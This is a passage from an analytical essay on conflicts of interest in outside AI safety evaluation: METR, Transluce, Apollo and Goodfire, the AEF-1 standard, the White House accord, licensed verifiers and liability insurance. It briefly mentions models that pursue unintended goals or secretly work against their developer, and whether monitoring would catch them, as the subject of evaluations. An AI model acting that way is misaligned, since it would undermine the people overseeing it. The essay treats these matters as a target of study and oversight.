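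Under the new arrangement, METR staff have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, a power banks don't have over their supervisors. METR also has only about 35 employees to check a company of thousands. The point about revocable access is sound, but the evidence does not support Gyges's further claim that the comparison is a deliberate lie.

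### Who decides what METR can publish

A developer that shares secrets with an evaluator will want some control over what it publishes. METR's terms have varied:

| Work | What METR saw | What the developer could do | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model, samples of its reasoning and a checklist of assurances | Review the text before publication | Details of the checklist, some longer samples of reasoning, and background on an interim report |
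| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact information that was not public, but not hide that it had done so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

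Lucas Sato of METR said that none of the GPT-5 redactions affected the evaluation's conclusions or tone. He considered OpenAI's review reasonable because METR did not intend the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That reasoning would not apply to the 2026 work, which Anthropic presents as a way of holding itself publicly accountable.

METR's right to disclose redactions improves on the veto. But as METR has gained access to more of Anthropic's secrets, its conclusions have come to depend on evidence that readers cannot see. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement, so its conflicts of interest matter more.

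Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, had warned about this problem in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that the science of how humans might lose control of AI was too young for outsiders to treat assessments as routine audits. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm. Cotra wanted the evidence to be public so that other researchers could debate it.

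### METR's own test for conflicts

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a thought experiment, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in the relevant report.

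This test is demanding because it covers friendships, past jobs and anything else an outsider might care about, while a list of forbidden relationships would leave gaps. But METR's own staff have to imagine what the outsider would think. They work in a small field where people regularly live with, marry and hire one another, so a connection that would surprise most readers may seem ordinary to them.

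METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to stand aside, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This would be a sensible precaution, because the firm would not need to understand AI and METR would no longer be the only judge of how its ties might look to an outsider.

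### The mapping of 519 evaluations

METR is one of a few organisations named repeatedly in developers' safety documents. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, listed all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and matched each to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders.

Developers had carried out about 353 of the evaluations (68%) themselves. The remaining 166 or so averaged just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' system cards, and developers had funded some of them. The evaluators' funding came mainly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than it would have been under random allocation.

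Funding can easily be more concentrated than random allocation would produce, because donors specialise. A field with few donors who care about catastrophic risk will have concentrated funding even if every evaluator is scrupulous. Concentration still makes agreement between evaluators less informative, because three evaluators that one fund chose for the same approach may also share blind spots.

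Counting evaluations also gives a short test of one ability the same weight as a long investigation of a developer's safeguards, so the 68% figure does not show how much of the important work developers did themselves.

The mapping covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, which can make honest organisations look worse than secretive ones. An evaluator that publishes every grant will have many visible ties, while one that publishes nothing will seem to have none. Money can also pass through an intermediary. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. Someone who looked only at METR's immediate donors would see RAND. (Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.)

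### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that evaluate AI or study how to do it. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results. METR contributed to the standard and used it for a report on frontier risks in May 2026.

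AEF-1 has separate conditions for control, for conflict-of-interest policies and for disclosure:

- **Control (2.2).** The company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.
- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The specific questions cover shares, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and whether staff working on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

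The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, calls for evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and office space as senior employees who assess comparable risks, and to speak to staff candidly and in private. Under its conditions, evaluators could go directly to the company's board. They could also publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited check, in which the company could remove only sensitive material such as intellectual property, customers' data and security details.

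The exception for intellectual property is broad. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Most developers would call that intellectual property, so they could meet the letter's condition and still withhold the most important evidence.

The letter also says that evaluators should have no significant other business with frontier developers, and no payment that depends on their findings. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the heads of Artificial Analysis and SaferAI and a co-founder of the insurer AIUC. Many signatories would gain work or influence if developers embedded more evaluators. But the chief executive of Artificial Analysis signed even though the rule on other business might exclude the company from this work, because it sells private tests to developers.

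### Recent jobs and job offers

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay, in November 2026, by pointing to AEF-1. In December Bak-Coleman published a second essay, about what the standard leaves out.

The clearest gap in the checklist is its question about employment, which covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Somebody who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering an offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

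Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's May 2026 report, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. Bak-Coleman also cites Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Neither example shows a biased result, and both careers are easy to find online, but readers should not have to look up every contributor's career.

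The Forum's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, as worded, already covers recent jobs and pending offers. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so an evaluator may not think to disclose conflicts the form doesn't ask about. Adding "or in the past four years, or in prospect" would take almost no effort.

### Competitors' control

AEF-1's rule on control applies only to the company that provides the system under evaluation. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic's systems without breaking the rule. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held, but could still call itself independent. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with how the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join their discussions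 but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the company, and minority investors often have little. If Goodfire were biased, the bias would also be unusual, because OpenAI would be paying an assessor that had a reason to judge it too harshly.

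The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap by saying that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators, but it does not specify how large a stake counts as ownership. A limit on any developer's holding, such as 5%, would be easier to apply.

### Relatives and friends

AEF-1's questions about shares cover those held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who left a developer and gave his shares to his sister, and notes that no specific question in the checklist would reveal this.

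A relative may also have influence without owning shares. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That removes the most direct conflict, but a conflict over an expected job would remain if the appointment was already being discussed during the investigation. METR's reported reply did not address whether it was.

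Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* has a similar limit. It bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it, or have a significant financial interest in it directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. This minimum doesn't cover siblings, close friends or former housemates, although staff also have to report other potential conflicts. Since no rule could list every friendship, METR's question about a reasonable outsider suits these cases better, as long as somebody outside METR helps to answer it.

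### Access to the next model

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. This is the hardest criticism to answer, because a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back need not give a reason. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to return, but readers learn almost nothing from this because every evaluator does.

The September letter calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. METR already has such funding, because its donors do not depend on Anthropic's approval. Neither measure would prevent a developer from choosing a different evaluator. Appointing evaluators for a fixed term of several years would help, and so would a law that let someone other than the developer choose them.

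### Donors with shares in developers

AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, according to Bak-Coleman. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Employees often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people who probably had stakes in companies it evaluates.

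Transluce publishes these proportions every year, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. But it counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. Someone who resigned in March with $50 million of shares and donated in April would not count.

METR's stricter ban on donations from employees does not exclude money from investors either. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money has come largely from Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor who also supports SaferAI. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic.

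Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Those donors no longer gain personally if the shares rise, but the charity would still have more to give away, as with the Anthropic founders' pledges. METR has many donors, so the effect on any single report is probably tiny. The stakes are still worth disclosing, because readers comparing Anthropic with a rival may want to know that several of the field's funders hold shares in Anthropic but not in the rival.

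### Is the field simply too small?

Developers and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small and close-knit community, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating their models. The argument has some merit, because an evaluator who has trained large models is more likely to notice when a developer has run a test badly.

A shortage of experts justifies excluding fewer people, but it doesn't justify disclosing less about them. Evaluators can publish their staff's recent jobs and talks about future jobs, along with donors' shareholdings, without losing any staff. They can also divide the work, so that a former OpenAI employee assesses Anthropic and somebody else assesses OpenAI. The field's small size explains the overlap among its researchers better than the overlap among its boards and donors. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR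 board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Dattani also co-founded AIUC, which has taken money from an Anthropic co-founder. A board needs some technical knowledge, but it could recruit members from auditing, medicine or aviation who have no ties to AI companies.

METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at leading AI laboratories. This should also make it easier for staff to turn down job offers from developers, although a base salary does not make up for the shares that developers give their staff.

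### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

Ties and incentives show where an evaluator might be biased, but outsiders can also examine METR's conduct, because it has published enough reviews of Anthropic. Every few months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models, which covers dangers such as misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples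 missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write this, especially the part about monitoring, which gave readers unwelcome information they could not have found themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let it appear without redactions. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. After this criticism, Anthropic gave METR more access rather than excluding it.

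The reviews follow a pattern, though, in which METR criticizes Anthropic's argument but agrees that the risk is low. This is tolerable for Anthropic, because a finding of high risk would put far more pressure on it to stop using a model than a complaint about weak evidence does. An honest evaluator would write the same reviews if the risk really was low, but the reviews can't rule out a subtler bias in the overall verdict. A review in which METR judged the risk to be high, against Anthropic's wishes, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

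Like the Future of Life Institute, METR has a reason to be harsh, because severe criticism may help it raise money from donors who worry about AI, even though it endangers METR's access.

### A worked example: the November 2026 assessment

METR's largest study of Anthropic examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

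METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Using models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

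METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was doing the work. The AEF-1 checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate because that question doesn't cover talks about a future job. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a job there could have been worth far more than its salary.

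The test in METR's policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all this would trust the assessment materially less. Anthropic would have wanted METR to support its public statement in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in its private report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

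Contradicting a prospective employer in public is some evidence of independence, but it is weaker evidence here because the finding did not clearly harm Anthropic. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and METR's result supported him. Investors may also welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. An evaluator who wanted a job at Anthropic had no obvious reason to lower the estimate and perhaps a slight reason to raise it.

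METR's estimate could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the index. A small, unconscious bias can affect the choice between reasonable methods. But most of the METR staff involved shared the main conclusion, so one person is unlikely to have determined it.

Outsiders would normally settle the question by redoing the analysis, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more than most evaluators provide. Many people will never see that table. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Scripps News site, attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group".

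Disclosure alone was probably not enough by METR's own test. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely mostly on their trust in the evaluators, and they will trust them less after learning that one might soon work for Anthropic. METR should have taken that person off the assessment when the talks began, or at least kept them away from the main estimate and said so. With a team this small, that might have delayed the report by a week or two. A rule barring evaluators from discussing jobs with a company until some months after assessing it would avoid the delay, though it might make evaluation a less attractive career.

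### When staff talk to evaluators

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who will speak frankly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

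The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may overlap. A researcher could have a good reason to speak to METR and still share something that company policy did not allow, and outsiders do not know exactly what the three disclosed. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Those who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say less, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out. The Forum's September letter calls for candid conversations with staff and for protecting evaluators from retaliation, but its conditions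 do not include protection for employees who talk to evaluators.

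## Auditors hired by the developers they audit

METR can refuse developers' fees because donors pay for its work. Few auditors have that choice, and the main American plans for outside oversight of AI expect developers to hire their own auditors. One of these plans, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), is already under way. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

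Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up. The company monitors its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

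The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to these with the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
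| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for its own controls, and try to get a committee of independent directors to review whether it has kept to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline and will start work a month before the standards are due. The companies will write those standards themselves, so a company that sets undemanding standards could pass an honest audit.

The auditor's task is vague too. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls were "operating as intended", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The first could be a yearly check of procedures, while the second sounds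 like continuous testing of the models, and a company could choose whichever was cheaper.

### What counts as independent

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise even if it hired the firm that helped design its controls, agreed on a scope that left out the largest risks, and published a favourable report.

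Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of the assessors' own work. She also suggests accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so these rules would probably bring it business and might exclude some of its competitors. A small research group that is good at finding dangerous behaviour in models might struggle to get accredited.

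She can be right about the problem even though she has an interest in the remedy. Anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing by reading the accord, which is at most two pages long. She also concedes that auditing experience doesn't qualify a firm to judge how a model behaves, and that technical evaluators are needed as well. But recommendations of accreditation deserve more scepticism, because the most confident ones tend to come from people who are already accredited.

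### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has presented its new programme of outside assessments as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. On 16 November 2026 it named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what OpenAI wants from each:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Six people will work on it for four months.
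- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

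OpenAI chose all four auditors but does not pay all of them. METR takes no fees from developers. Transluce has also refused payment for this pilot, although OpenAI will supply computing power, equipment and desks. Apollo Research normally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, so OpenAI is probably paying it. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from those companies, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire is a commercial company, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

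The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable security measure, but it also lets OpenAI reject an assessor it finds difficult. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which puts some pressure on OpenAI to agree.

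Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even though these could be its most worrying findings. This is a serious restriction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for embedding evaluators because many risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally.

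Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not settle a dispute. The committee should be harder to mislead than the public, but it oversees the company that a damaging finding might hurt.

Apollo's terms deal more carefully with bad news. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

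Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant, but not what the engineer said. Readers would have to guess how serious it was. The rule does give OpenAI reasonable protection against having rumours published as findings.

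Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantial conversation. After the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, few employees are likely to contact Apollo this way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these limits with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

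OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. This plan may well produce a better assessment, but it also means Transluce is negotiating its next round of access while writing its first report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. If OpenAI committed to these for several years with the same assessors, the assessors would have less to lose from each report.

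### Goodfire's ties to both companies

Goodfire's connection to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, at first appeared to be its main conflict of interest. In April 2025, Anthropic was one of several investors in Goodfire's $50 million funding round, which was led by Menlo Ventures, also a large investor in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose such stakes but does not bar them.

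Anthropic owns only a small stake in Goodfire, so it cannot easily influence what Goodfire's researchers write. The more practical danger is that Goodfire will see how OpenAI trains its models and that the details will leak to Anthropic, which would gain far more from them than from a harsh assessment of its rival.

But Goodfire may have had a stronger reason to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. A possible sale affects a company's judgement much as a job offer affects an individual's, except that every shareholder benefits. If Anthropic still owned 1% of Goodfire, it would receive $50 million from OpenAI in a $5 billion sale. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence, but OpenAI could make another offer.

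None of this matters much if Goodfire is really a consultant. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models, so they have little reason to want flattering results. Problems would arise if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent assurance, or if Goodfire later assessed safeguards it had helped to build. OpenAI lists Goodfire among its "embedded assessors", which encourages the public to treat the company as an assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. A ban on takeover talks during an assessment and for a year afterwards would be a sensible addition.

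### Verifiers licensed by the state

Several laws and bills would replace voluntary arrangements with licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, "regulatory markets". Under this model, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find the best methods. Hadfield worked out an early version with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

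Dean Ball, a policy writer who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has argued for a version he calls "private governance". The non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how far the idea has spread:

| | Who supervises the verifiers | What the developer gets | Status |
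|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Federal overseers, who receive the verifiers' reports | Compliance with a legal duty, for the largest developers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| SB 813 (California) | The state attorney general | A shield from tort liability, meaning lawsuits over harm | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's pilot | The consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | Help in court, but not a complete shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |

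Virginia has also told a state commission to study the model. Under all three schemes in the table, developers would typically choose and pay the verifier.

The legal benefit of certification makes a lenient verifier more valuable to a developer. Suppose meeting a strict verifier's standard costs a developer $10 million and meeting a lenient one's costs $2 million. If both certificates give the same protection in court, the developer saves $8 million by choosing the lenient verifier. SB 813's legal shield would have made that choice especially valuable and left people harmed by a badly checked model to bear the losses. Connecticut's law is safer in this respect because a court can still hold a certified developer liable.

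A developer with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary verification scheme. Compulsory verification under the FRONTIER Act stops large developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, because each must hire a verifier. But it also gives all of them, including those that would never have volunteered, a reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

### Do competition and licences keep verifiers strict?

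Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) point out that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that rules written today may be useless in two years. Private verifiers can hire specialists and change their methods quickly. Competition should reward those that find real problems at a lower cost, if customers, investors and courts can recognise good work. A developer that wants to win a hospital or a bank as a customer may then prefer a demanding verifier with a good reputation.

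These arguments support using private verifiers, but they do not explain why a developer should choose its own. A regulator could license ten verifiers, let them compete on quality, and assign them to developers.

For verifiers to compete on strictness, buyers must also be able to tell strict certificates from lenient ones. Buyers could rarely do this with credit ratings, even with thousands of bonds to compare. It will be harder with only a handful of AI developers and few known accidents, so developers are likely to choose verifiers on price and convenience.

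Licensing is the stronger safeguard. A regulator can discover a bad certificate before a disaster by repeating some of the verifier's tests. Suppose a verifier can earn $1 million by passing a developer that should fail, but will lose $5 million of future profit if the regulator finds out and takes away its licence. Passing the developer would lose the verifier money on average if the chance of detection were more than one in five. Repeating a random quarter of certifications would therefore be enough, if the second check always found the fault. But the regulator would need officials with much of the expertise that IVOs were supposed to make unnecessary.

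The regulator also needs grounds for removing a licence. Under a 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general could have withdrawn a verifier's status if the verifier misdescribed its methods, failed to follow them, lost its independence from the AI industry or certified a model that went on to cause significant harm. The last ground is the easiest to establish, but it applies only after the harm has happened. A verifier could also follow a weak plan for years without giving the state a reason to act. The FRONTIER Act's reports to federal overseers might help expose such a verifier if the overseers compare its findings with those of its competitors.

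A regulator may hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence even when it has good grounds. If Connecticut's department approved five verifiers of equal size, removing one would leave a fifth of certified companies without a valid certificate. American prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when they had evidence that the accounting firm KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier, leaving four large accounting firms. Prosecutors settled with KPMG, and many observers thought they were afraid of reducing the four to three. The threat of losing a licence disciplines verifiers best when there are enough of them that the regulator could do without any one, but a larger number also gives developers more chances to find a lenient one.

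Europe has used a similar system for medical devices for decades. Governments authorise private certifiers, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew in advance when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The fraud came to light in 2010, after French officials inspected the factory. Because PIP deceived its certifier, the case does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with a client. But a certifier that inspects without warning risks losing clients to one that gives notice, and unannounced inspections became standard only after the European Union intervened.

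### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI's essay in AI Frontiers accepts that private firms may be better than the government at judging AI risk, but objects to paying them for a favourable opinion. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so insurers have a direct reason to investigate developers carefully and charge the dangerous ones more.

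Suppose a developer buys $100 million of insurance, and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it, for an expected cost of $1 million a year. If the true chance is 2%, the insurer loses an average of $1 million a year because of its mistake. An auditor that underestimated the risk by the same amount would still keep its fee and might never discover the error.

Developers could still shop around for the lowest insurance quote. If three insurers make independent estimates of the expected annual claims, with a typical error of $200,000, the lowest estimate will be about $170,000 too low on average. The same effect inflates bond ratings when an issuer publishes the best of three. But the insurer that wins the business with the lowest quote also has to pay the claims. After a few years of losses, it will either add a margin to its quotes or go bankrupt.

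That correction works for frequent losses, such as leaked customer data or an AI agent giving unauthorised refunds, but it fails for rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, which is an expected cost of $100 million a year. An insurer with $2 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $2 million a year. Its financial incentive therefore covers only 2% of the expected harm. It also has a 98% chance of going 20 years without paying a claim, however careless it is.

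Requiring insurers to hold more capital would help, but no insurer could cover the largest losses that people fear from AI. American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. AI developers could have a similar pool, but only a handful of them would fund it, and the same accident might bankrupt several at once.

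Insurance also covers only the harm that somebody can successfully sue for. If a model helps thousands of criminals slightly, few victims will be able to prove it, and the insurer will have no reason to charge for the damage. Insurers don't usually publish their assessments either. After an accident, an insurer is on the developer's side in court, because both lose money if the victims win. An assessment that found serious weaknesses would help those victims, so the insurer has a reason to keep it confidential or not write it down.

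### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since it also covers new technology, deliberate attackers and faults that thousands of customers share. For years, many insurers set prices mainly by a customer's size and industry, and asked only basic questions about security. Claims from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, rose sharply around 2020. Insurers then raised prices and started refusing customers that lacked simple protections, such as a second login step. This is good evidence that losses make insurers stricter, but only after several years.

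Insurers reacted differently to the risk of a catastrophe. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread around the world and disabled much of the drug company Merck's computer network. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but several of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, had decided that cyber policies must exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

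An insurer that excludes a risk no longer has a reason to measure it. A law requiring AI insurance would therefore have to forbid insurers from excluding the disasters it is meant to prevent. Insurers might then refuse to sell the policies. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If nobody will insure a frontier developer, the government has to choose between stopping the developer and taking on the risk itself. Supporters of compulsory insurance could reasonably reply that the government ought to know when no insurer will cover a risk at any price.

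Insurance therefore looks like a good way to pay for judgements about common and moderate harms, but a poor substitute for verification where the harm could be enormous. An insurer can also require an audit and choose the auditor, which would stop the developer from selecting a lenient one.

### AIUC's standard, certificate and policy

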